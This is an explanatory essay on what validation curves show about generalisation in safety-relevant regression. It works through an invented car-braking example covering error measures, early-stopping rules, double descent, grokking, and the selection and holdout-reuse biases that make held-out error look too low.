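# Validation curves as evidence of generalisation in safety-relevant regression

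## What a validation curve is and what it is asked to prove

A validation curve plots a machine-learning model's error on held-out data against training time. Engineers train a neural network by running the same examples through it many times and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. They hold back other examples and measure the network's error on them at regular intervals during training. If the error falls and then levels off, training appears to have gone well, and authors often present the curve as evidence that the model is fit for use.

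The value of that evidence depends on what the model is for. Regression means predicting a number rather than a category, and a regression task is safety-relevant when a large enough error can contribute to an accident. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) estimate a helicopter's take-off weight, which no on-board sensor measures. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) deals with fatigue life, which is how long aircraft parts last under repeated load. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) deals with the factor of safety of slopes, roughly the strength of the soil divided by the strength needed to keep the slope standing. The dangerous error is to estimate the weight too low, or the fatigue life or factor of safety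 too high.

### The braking example and its error measures

In this invented example, a car maker wants a network that estimates braking distance from the car's speed, its load, the brake pressure and the reading of a rain sensor. Test drivers record 10,000 stops on dry and wet roads and measure the distance each time. The engineers divide the stops at random into three sets. They use 8,000 stops, the training set, to adjust the network's weights. Another 1,000, the validation set, help them decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. They leave the remaining 1,000, the test set, untouched until they have made all such decisions.

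*IRIS* (2026), a paper on interpreting spectral images of the galactic centre, describes validation data as serving "for statistics only". That is true of the weights, which are not adjusted using validation examples. But when researchers use those statistics to choose which version of a network to keep, the validation set influences the model, which is why they also need a test set.

Training needs a loss, a formula that turns a wrong prediction into a penalty. The training procedure changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss on the training set. For regression the usual loss is the squared error, and its average is the mean squared error (MSE). Engineers often report the mean absolute error (MAE) instead, because it is in the units of the thing predicted. With $y_i$ for the measured distance of stop $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the predicted one and $n$ for the number of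 stops:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i| \qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 \qquad R^2=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}_0}$$

The last of these, R squared, compares the model with a baseline that always predicts the average measured distance. $\text{MSE}_0$ is the baseline's mean squared error on the same stops. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as the baseline scores 0.

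Suppose five stops measure 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 m, and the network predicts 21, 28, 41, 47 and 63 m. The errors are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 3 m, so the MAE is 2.0 m, the MSE is 4.8 square metres and R squared is 0.976. If the last prediction were 73 m instead of 63 m, the MAE would double to 4.0 m, while the MSE would rise almost eightfold, to 36.8 square metres, because squaring gives large errors more weight. R squared also depends on how widely the measured values spread. The original five errors, on stops measuring 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m, would give an R squared of −1.4. The network would be just as accurate in metres, but its MSE would be higher than that of a model that always predicted the mean of the measured distances.

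The vertical axis of a validation curve often shows the loss rather than an error in physical units. The materials study *Deep Learning-Guided Toughening of Irregular Growth-Inspired Metamaterials* plots the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. It cautions that this loss is not directly equivalent to MAE or R squared in physical units. A reader would have to convert such a curve before comparing it with a safety limit in metres.

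### How one point on the curve is computed

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In the braking example the network processes all 8,000 training stops, in small batches, with an adjustment of the weights after each batch. At the end of the epoch the software saves a copy of the network, a checkpoint. It then holds the weights fixed, runs the 1,000 validation stops through the network, takes the size of each error and averages. Writing $f_t$ for the network as it stands after epoch $t$ and $x_i$ for the inputs of stop $i$, the height of the curve at $t$ is

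$$E_{\text{val}}(t)=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}|y_i-f_t(x_i)|$$

After the first epoch the validation MAE is 6.0 m. By epoch 40 the thousand errors add up to 2,100 m, so the MAE is 2.1 m. By epoch 100 it has risen to 2.4 m. The training MAE, which the engineers compute in the same way on the training stops, keeps falling and reaches 1.2 m. After epoch 40 the network is overfitting, which means it is fitting peculiarities of its 8,000 training stops, such as a measurement error or an unusual tyre, that do not recur in other stops. The engineers keep the checkpoint from epoch 40, a practice known as early stopping.

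Only some real curves have this shape. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a study of walking robots, the validation loss of a network that predicts camera images reached its minimum of 0.691 at epoch 27. It then rose slowly while the training loss continued to fall, and the study kept the checkpoint from epoch 27. *PIML-OFEM* (2026), on a method of structural analysis, trained for far longer, until epoch 897. Its validation MAE fell from 0.090 after the first epoch to 0.021 at the hundredth and eventually to 0.016. The slope study has the widest gap between training and validation losses. Its training losses fell by two to eight orders of magnitude, while its validation losses fell much less and reached their lowest points early. The study's explanation is that 800 to 1,000 training cases only weakly constrain a network with 200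 inputs.

### Two words with several meanings

Many engineers would call all of these graphs learning curves, but the term can also mean a plot of error against the amount of training data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve it for that plot and call the plot against epochs a training curve, though they concede that much of the neural-network literature does the opposite. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish observation learning curves, which have the number of examples on the horizontal axis, from iteration learning curves, which have training time.

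To draw the observation curve for the braking example, the engineers would train separate networks on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 stops and plot the final error of each. This would help them decide whether to have the drivers record more stops. The validation curve comes from a single training run, and all hundred of its points use the same 8,000 training stops. Mohr and van Rijn call this the crucial difference. The number of observations stays fixed however long training lasts, so the curve shows only how much the learner can get out of them. *Validation curves*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, confusingly uses "validation curve" for a third plot, which shows a model's score against one of its hyperparameters (settings the engineers choose, such as the number of layers).

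The word "validation" causes more trouble, because engineers from different fields work on the same safety case and use the word differently. In machine learning, it refers to the data used to tune and choose a model. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives two other meanings in section 3.1.14.1 of Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (a proposed Issue 03 now exists; EASA, 2026). In systems engineering, validation answers the question "Did we build the right item?", with the emphasis on requirements. In simulation, EASA follows the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, for whom validation determines how well a model represents empirical data for its intended use, with the emphasis on accuracy.

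Three engineers can honestly report that they have validated the same braking network and mean different things. A machine-learning engineer means that they used 1,000 stops to pick epoch 40. A systems engineer means that they asked whether "average error below 3 m" is the right requirement for this car, and they may have decided that it is not. A simulation engineer means that they compared the network's predictions with measured stops, taking into account the roads on which the car will rely on those predictions. Only the machine-learning engineer needs a validation curve.

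The US FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a medical device can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. It tells manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning in their submissions. The boundary between validation and test data can also blur. Valot and colleagues define test data as data that "test (validate)" a model's performance and played no part in training it. Read literally, this definition would include a set already used to choose the checkpoint.

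### Three claims

Engineers use a validation curve to support three claims of very different strength: that training worked, that the model will do well on new data of the same kind, and that it will do well in conditions nobody sampled.

The curve is direct evidence that training worked. The braking network's average error on stops outside the training set fell from 6.0 m to 2.1 m, which it could not have achieved by merely memorising the training stops. *IRIS* makes a modest claim of this sort when it argues that near-identical losses on training and validation data rule out gross overfitting. But an error can be low even when the network has learned very little. In the slope study, the validation loss for one output, the state of the slope under gravity, was lowest at the first epoch, when the network was in effect predicting the average of its training cases. That average already had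 a relative squared error of around five in a million, so there was almost nothing left to learn.

The claim about new data of the same kind concerns the generalisation error, the expected error on a fresh example from a stated distribution. If $P$ stands for the distribution behind the recorded stops, the generalisation error of a network $f$ is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,|y-f(x)|$$

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows $P$. The validation MAE estimates it from 1,000 draws, and the estimate is sound if the validation stops are independent of the training stops and played no part in choosing the network. But in the braking example, the engineers picked epoch 40 because its validation error was the lowest of a hundred epochs, so 2.1 m is probably somewhat lower than the network's true error. For this reason, scikit-learn's documentation warns that a validation score is biased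 once it has guided the tuning, and recommends a separate test set. With that correction, the inference is reasonable. *An optimization-driven hierarchical deep learning approach using the Gray Langurs algorithm*, an earthquake-prediction study, treats two steadily falling curves with little distance between them as a good sign of generalisation, which is broadly right for data of the same kind.

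A validation curve does not test conditions that nobody sampled. Suppose the car meets ice, which the test drivers never did. Under uniform braking, a car needs a distance $d=v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists friction values of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt and 0.1 to 0.2 for an icy road. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the middle of each range gives about 27 m on a dry road, 45 m on a wet one and 136 m on ice. On a cold, clear morning, the rain sensor reads "dry" despite the ice. If the network then gives the same estimate as for a dry road, that estimate is more than 100 m too short.

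The validation curve would not have shown this. The 2.1 m is an average over dry and wet stops, with no icy stops included, so the curve would look the same if the network coped well with ice. Training for more epochs or adding another 10,000 stops on the same roads would not help. The metamaterials study acknowledges this limit in its own work. Its training and validation losses both fell without drifting apart, yet it still states that loss histories alone "cannot establish predictive reliability outside the sampled design domain".

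Safety usually depends on this last claim, because drivers have to brake on whatever road they are on. In EASA's definitions, generalisation concerns unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, while robustness means maintaining performance "under all foreseeable conditions", including emergencies.

One fair objection is that the car maker could forbid the use of the estimator on ice. Engineers do limit models in this way, and they call the permitted range of conditions the operational design domain. If the recorded stops represented that domain faithfully, evidence about data of the same kind would be enough. But these limits are hard to enforce. EASA uses the term novelty for a case that lies inside the domain as the engineers described it, but would have fallen outside if they had thought to include one more parameter. The icy morning is such a case when the domain consists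 only of ranges for the network's four inputs, because speed, load, brake pressure and rain reading are all within their limits, and a check on those limits would let the estimate through.

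## How the curve is read and when training is stopped

Engineers read a validation curve next to the training curve, which plots the same error on the training set. They look at how high and how far apart the two curves are, and whether they are still falling. Each common shape has a standard diagnosis, but most shapes can also have other causes.

### Common shapes and their causes

The training and validation MAE of the braking network could both settle at 5 m for several reasons. The usual diagnosis is underfitting, meaning that the network is too small, or has trained too briefly, to capture how braking distance depends on the inputs. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or missing information can produce the same two curves. For example, if tyre wear changes the distance by several metres and no sensor measures it, a larger network will not help.

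A widening gap between training and validation error usually means overfitting. In the braking example, the gap grows from 0.4 m at epoch 40 to 1.2 m at epoch 100. A constant gap may only mean that the validation set happens to contain more of the difficult wet stops.

Dropout and augmentation can hide a gap between training and validation error. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and augmentation alters the training examples, for instance by adding noise to the sensor readings. Both make the task harder during training, and engineers normally turn both off for validation. If the software logs a training MAE of 2.2 m with dropout on and a validation MAE of 2.1 m with it off, the network appears not to overfit. Measuring the training error again with dropout off might give 1.6 m, which is 0.5 m below the validation error. Many programs can also hide a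 gap by averaging the training error over the epoch, while the weights are still improving, but measuring the validation error only at the end.

A plateau can come from the learning rate, although engineers often take it as a sign that training has finished. When the steps are too large, the weights keep overshooting and the training and validation errors level off. Many training schedules cut the learning rate at fixed epochs, and both errors can then drop sharply. The curve can also go flat after a cut because the steps have become too small to make progress.

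A noisy curve often means that the validation set is small. If the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 2 m, the standard error of their average over $n$ stops is $2/\sqrt{n}$ m, or 0.06 m for 1,000 stops and 0.28 m for 50. Because the engineers use the same stops at every epoch, part of this error shifts the whole curve up or down without making it jagged, so even a smooth curve can be too high or too low. Large training steps also make a curve jagged, whatever the size of the validation set.

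### Prechelt's stopping rules

The simplest way to stop early is to end training the first time the validation error rises. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, uses a curve from a small network to show why this is risky. The curve has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and the lowest is at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have cut the training time to about a seventh but left the validation error about 1% higher. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, cites a proof that even a linear network with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs can have up to $n$ such local minima.

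Prechelt therefore defined three families of rules. They use the lowest validation error so far, $E_{\text{opt}}(t)$, and the generalisation loss, which is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds it:

$$GL(t)=100\left(\frac{E_{\text{val}}(t)}{E_{\text{opt}}(t)}-1\right)$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ stops training once this loss exceeds $\alpha$. A second quantity, training progress, measures how far the average training error over the last $k$ epochs lies above the lowest training error in those epochs, in parts per thousand:

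$$P_k(t)=1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t}E_{\text{tr}}(t')}{k\cdot\min_{t'=t-k+1}^{t}E_{\text{tr}}(t')}-1\right)$$

The rule $PQ_\alpha$ stops training when the quotient $GL(t)/P_k(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$. It tolerates a larger rise in validation error while the training error is still falling quickly, because Prechelt assumed that the validation error may then fall again. $UP_s$ stops training when the validation error has risen over $s$ successive strips of $k$ epochs, however small the rises. Prechelt used strips of five epochs and checked the validation error at the end of each. Every rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation error seen before the stop.

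Suppose the validation MAE of the braking network develops as follows, falling steadily between epochs 25 and 40:

| Epoch | 15 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation MAE (m) | 2.60 | 2.65 | 2.45 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.16 | 2.19 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 2.28 |

At epoch 20 the generalisation loss is $100(2.65/2.60-1)=1.9$, so $GL_1$ stops there, before the validation curve reaches its lowest values. $GL_5$ continues until epoch 70, when the generalisation loss reaches 5.7. $PQ_{0.5}$ also uses the training errors. Over epochs 76 to 80 these fall from 1.34 to 1.30 m in steps of 0.01 m, which gives a progress of 15.4. The generalisation loss at epoch 80 is 8.6, so the quotient is 0.56 and exceeds 0.5 for the first time.

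| Rule | Stops after epoch | Checkpoint kept | Its validation MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $GL_1$ | 20 | epoch 15 | 2.60 m |
| $UP_2$ | 60 | epoch 40 | 2.10 m |
| $GL_5$ | 70 | epoch 40 | 2.10 m |
| $PQ_{0.5}$ | 80 | epoch 40 | 2.10 m |

To compare the rules on real data, Prechelt trained 12 small network designs on 12 problems, three of them regression. He divided each dataset in three ways and trained each network three times on each division, making 1,296 runs in all. For every run he recorded where each of 14 rules would have stopped training. The slowest rules gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest, but training took about four times as long. Training reached the run's lowest validation error before stopping in only about 80% of runs under the slowest rules, and in about 60% under the fastest.

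The $GL$ rules did badly on "building", one of the regression problems. One of its three data splits was the only one in the study made in time order instead of at random. Prechelt did not isolate the cause, but engineers who split their records by date have reason to be careful with these rules.

Most engineers now use a simpler rule called patience, which ends training after a set number of epochs without a new minimum. With a patience of 20, the braking network would stop at epoch 60 and keep the checkpoint from epoch 40. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), a regression study of cloud cover, uses a patience of 50 iterations and ignores improvements below a small tolerance. Current software also still includes Prechelt's rules; the documentation hosted by JuliaHub lists the $PQ$ rule with a default threshold of 0.75.

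Stopping training with a patience rule can lower accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs. They compared a patience of 20 with choosing the best checkpoint after the full run, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best test result anywhere in that run. When they trained with the standard classification loss and used validation accuracy to choose the checkpoint, the 95th percentile of the shortfall was 10% after full runs and 20% with patience. On image datasets with the same loss, patience made little difference. The study did not cover regression, but its remedy also applies there. Where computing time allows, it is better to complete the run and choose the checkpoint afterwards.

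### When the error falls a second time

All these rules assume that once the validation error has risen for long enough, it will not fall to a new low. There is a theoretical reason to expect at least one turn. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, study linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With a chosen probability, the expected absolute error on new data is at most

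$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i|+\frac{2C\lVert a\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}+\varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the vector of weights, $\lVert a\rVert$ its length, $C$ a limit on the size of the inputs, and $\varepsilon$ an allowance for an unlucky sample. Training lowers the average training error but makes the weights grow from zero, so the sum falls and then rises. Hoang and colleagues calculate a stopping time from this trade-off without a validation set. Their method suits models with no more parameters than examples, and they note that the sum may fall again later.

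Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, observed such a second fall in image classifiers. They gave up to 20% of the training images wrong labels (label noise) and trained networks of different sizes for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error fell throughout training in small networks, and fell and then rose in medium-sized ones. In large networks it fell, rose until the network had fitted nearly all the training labels, and then fell again, sometimes below its first minimum. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent. A stopping rule with ordinary patience would end training during the rise and miss any better network that came later.

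How this can happen in regression is easiest to see in the model of Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, a linear model trained on squared error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns some patterns in the data much faster than others. If the fast patterns are noisy and the slow ones are clean, the network first learns the fast patterns, then fits their noise, and only later learns the slow ones. A version with one pattern of each kind can be worked by hand. Let $a=0.9^t$ be the fraction of the fast pattern still unlearned after $t$ steps, $b=0.999^t$ the same fraction for the slow pattern, and 0.5 the strength of the noise. The expected squared error on new data is then

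$$E(t)=a^2+0.5\,(1-a)^2+b^2$$

The validation error starts at 2.0 and falls to 1.31 by step 11. By step 40 the network has fitted most of the noise, and the error has risen to 1.41. By step 2,000 it has learned most of the slow pattern, and the error is 0.52. Early stopping with a patience of 20 steps would end training at step 31 and keep a model with more than twice the error reached at step 2,000.

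In Stephenson and Lee's full model, double descent occurs only when the noise is above a threshold and the model has roughly as many parameters as examples. Early stopping does worse than full training only at intermediate noise levels, because with very strong noise the second minimum is no lower than the first. Their experiments with image classifiers showed a similar dependence on noise. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* also attributes double descent to parts of a network learning at different times, and finds that adjusting the step sizes for those parts can reduce it.

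In recent experiments, double descent depended heavily on the network and the data. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks on images with 30% label noise. Only the largest showed a second descent, which began after about 7,000 epochs. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports double descent for large classifiers trained on 7 million unbalanced events, but not for the same classifiers trained on 800,000 balanced ones.

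Sometimes the validation curve hardly rises at all. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, gave random labels to 1,400 of 7,000 training images. Shallow networks eventually got worse on new images, but large, deep ones did best after they had fitted every random label. In a simpler kind of model that the paper analyses mathematically, whether early stopping helps or hurts depends on the balance between the part that learns the general rule and the part that can memorise individual labels.

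Nearly all these experiments concern classification. For regression, the evidence comes mainly from linear models, so the braking engineers cannot tell in advance whether their network will improve again. They can find out by continuing one training run far beyond the point where their rule would stop it.

### Grokking

In double descent, validation error first falls, then rises and falls again. In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly long before it predicts held-out data well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this in *Grokking* when they trained a small network on half of all the possible equations in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took nearly a million to reach the same level. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before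 it began to fall. With more training data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, where every weight shrinks slightly at each training step.

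Their explanation starts from a model with more weights than training examples. The examples determine only some combinations of the weights, and training sets these quickly. The other combinations keep their random starting values, which do not affect the training error but spoil predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these values, multiplying them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, halving them takes about 6,900 steps.

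For 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the formulas of Xu and colleagues predict that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, but that the error on new data cannot fall that low before about step 12,000. With weight decay ten times weaker, the wait grows to about 120,000 steps. Engineers can shorten it by strengthening the decay or starting from smaller weights, but the decay strength has to suit the task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that grokking appears at intermediate strengths, while very strong decay prevents the network from fitting even its training data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds signal strength and the number of examples per input dimension to the factors that determine the delay.

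The proof assumes targets without noise, and Xu and colleagues leave the noisy case open. Measured braking distances contain noise, so the proof does not cover them. A network trained on the output of a deterministic simulation comes closer to meeting the proof's assumptions. If such a network has many more weights than training examples and weak weight decay, a high, flat validation curve may mean that training is unfinished.

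### Would more data help?

Suppose the engineers plot the observation curve, which shows error against data quantity, and find that networks trained on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 stops have validation MAEs of 3.5, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.1 m. Each doubling of the data has reduced the error by half as much as the one before. If this continues, 16,000 stops will give 2.0 m, and no amount of similar data will bring the error below 1.9 m. Another 8,000 stops would then be a poor use of the drivers' time, and a sensor for tyre wear might be a better investment.

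This kind of extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the last figure, which a different validation sample or different random starting weights could easily move by 5 cm. If the last figure were 2.15 m, the calculation would put the limit at 2.06 m, and if it were 2.05 m, at 1.63 m. The prediction for one further doubling would change much less than the one for unlimited data.

The curve may not fall steadily. Nakkiran and colleagues found translation networks that did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in a much simpler model, where the error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training examples. With fewer examples than that, adding more can make predictions worse. These peaks are typical of models trained to completion. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena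 Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the related peak in error as networks grow is no longer expected with early stopping.

### What the curve does show

The curve is a good way to detect failed optimisation. The error may rise sharply, oscillate widely or never fall below that of a model that always predicts the average distance. The engineers can check the cause by training on only 20 stops. A sufficiently large network should be able to fit these almost perfectly, unless two of them have the same inputs but different distances. If it cannot, the cause is probably the learning rate or an error in the code.

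Underfitting is also easy to confirm. If both errors stay well above the measurement error, the engineers can train a larger network or train for longer. If both errors then fall, the original network was underfitting. If neither falls, missing inputs are the more likely explanation.

Overfitting to the training sample appears as a rise in validation error while training error, measured with dropout and augmentation off, keeps falling. A single small rise may be noise, so the engineers should repeat the run with other random splits. A second descent might improve the braking network by epoch 10,000, but on the validation stops it is still worse at epoch 100 than at epoch 40. If the engineers end training too soon, they may miss a better network. The 2.1 m is still the validation error of the network they kept, though it is slightly optimistic because they chose the lowest point on the curve.

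## Why the held-out error can be too low

The braking network's validation error of 2.1 m may be lower than its error on new stops for two reasons. One is selection, because the engineers kept the checkpoint with the lowest of a hundred noisy error measurements. The other is leakage, where information from the held-out stops reaches the network during training. In this example, selection typically lowers the validation error by a few centimetres. Leakage can lower it much more, and it also makes the curve look better.

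### The lowest of many noisy measurements

Suppose the engineers had only 400 validation stops, and the absolute errors on single stops had a standard deviation of 1.6 m. The standard error of the MAE would be $\sigma=1.6/\sqrt{400}=0.08$ m. Suppose also that the curve has gone flat and that $K$ checkpoints are equally good, all with the same true MAE $\mu$. If their measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, checkpoint $k$ has a measured MAE of $\mu+\sigma Z_k$, where $Z_k$ is a standard normal variable. The engineers keep the checkpoint with the smallest measured MAE, and its expected value is

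$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k(\mu+\sigma Z_k)\Big]=\mu-\sigma m_K,\qquad m_K=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k Z_k\Big]$$

because the lowest of $K$ normal variables lies on average as far below the mean as the highest lies above it. With one checkpoint $m_1$ is 0 and there is no bias. With 50 checkpoints $m_{50}$ is 2.25, so the best one looks about 0.18 m better than it is. A network with a true error of 2.28 m would appear, on average, to have an error of 2.10 m.

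A short calculation gives an upper limit on $m_K$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda m_K}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\max_k Z_k}\big]\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z_k}\big]=K e^{\lambda^2/2}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The next one holds because the largest of $K$ positive terms never exceeds their sum. Taking logarithms gives $m_K\le(\ln K)/\lambda+\lambda/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The bias therefore grows very slowly with the number of checkpoints.

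| Equally good checkpoints | $m_K$ | Bias with 400 stops | Bias with 1,600 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.12 m | 0.06 m |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.18 m | 0.09 m |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.26 m | 0.13 m |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.31 m | 0.15 m |

The choice of checkpoint does no harm here because the checkpoints are equally good, and only the reported error is wrong. When the checkpoints differ in quality, noise can also lead the engineers to keep a worse one.

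Checkpoints from a single run are far from independent, because the engineers test them all on the same stops and networks a few epochs apart make almost the same predictions. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in the measurement error is common to all checkpoints, that part does not affect which checkpoint has the lowest measured error. Only the rest contributes to the bias, which shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_K$. With $\rho=0.9$, the bias falls from 0.18 m to 0.06 m. The engineers can estimate $\rho$ by correlating two checkpoints' absolute errors across the stops.

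A wide hyperparameter search weakens this protection. Networks with different numbers of layers or different inputs disagree more often, and a search may produce thousands of them. With 1,000 networks and $\rho=0.5$, the bias returns to 0.18 m. It is even larger if each network is the best checkpoint from its own run.

### Overfitting by tuning

Tuning a model's hyperparameters for too long can make it generalise worse, just as training it for too long can. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from an artificial problem for which they could compute the true error. They then adjusted a model's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is the average error when each part of the data is held out in turn. On average, the cross-validation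 error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

The risk that the held-out error is too low grows with the number of settings tuned to reduce it. On "heart", a real dataset with 170 training examples and 13 inputs, Cawley and Talbot compared a model that had one scale setting for all inputs with one that had a separate setting for each. The model with separate settings had a lower cross-validation error (a summed squared error of 37.0, against 42.6), but it misclassified 22.8% of test examples, against 16.7% for the simpler model.

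Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias in the reported error. Some researchers tune their hyperparameters once on all the data and then run cross-validation with those settings fixed. Even with only two hyperparameters, this underestimated the error rate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On the "thyroid" dataset, the estimate was 3.7% instead of 4.3%. They recommend repeating the tuning inside every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. These were classification problems, although the models learned by minimising squared error, as a regression model does.

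More recent evidence suggests that severe cases are a minority and that regression is less affected. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, excluding runs in which tuning had brought almost no improvement. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, meaning that the final settings did as well on test data as any that had led the search earlier. In about 10%, the final settings did worse than the first ones tried. In the collections that contained both regression and binary classification tasks, regression showed less overtuning. In one set of classification experiments, increasing the dataset from 500 to 5,000 examples nearly halved the odds of overtuning, and using repeated cross-validation instead of a single validation split lowered them by more than a third.

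### A reusable holdout

Selection becomes more dangerous when engineers use each held-out result to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random inputs and a random label of plus or minus one. No model can be expected to predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy on new examples. A simulated analyst then looked for inputs that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the held-out examples. Because the analyst had used the held-out labels to choose the inputs, each input matched those labels slightly better than chance, and combining 500 of them made the effect large.

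Their solution is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst may study the training set freely but can learn about the held-out set only by submitting a question, such as "What is this network's average error?" The error on each example must lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, and adds a little random noise to the threshold. For each question it then works as follows:

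1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set, and compare the difference with the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages are close.
4. If the difference is larger, return the held-out average with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

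To use this for the braking network, the engineers could cap errors at 20 m and divide them by 20, so that a threshold of 0.03 corresponds to 0.6 m. At epoch 40 the training MAE is 1.7 m and the validation MAE is 2.1 m. The difference of 0.4 m would normally fall below the threshold, so the engineers would receive the training MAE of 1.7 m. At epoch 100 the difference is 1.2 m, so they would receive 2.4 m with some noise and use one unit of budget.

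In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. However, its answers are too coarse for engineers to find the lowest point of a curve to within a few centimetres. Its guarantee also requires a great deal of data. Dwork and colleagues prove that the algorithm can answer a very large number of questions accurately as long as few of them reveal overfitting. For 100 questions, of which at most ten reveal overfitting, with a tolerance of 0.8 m and 95% confidence, the constants in their theorem imply that about 86 million stops are sufficient. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use, and they ran their experiment with looser settings, which the proof does not cover.

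### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

Researchers have reused some held-out datasets for years with little sign that this made the measured error too low. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The newest models, developed after the most reuse of the old test images, lost the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse.

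In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 classification contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their score on one part of the test data during the contest, and the organisers use another part to decide the winner. Kaggle usually divides these parts at random, so the researchers could rule out systematic differences between them in most of the contests. Even after thousands of entries, the two scores generally agreed closely, and among the best entries they typically differed by less than one percentage point.

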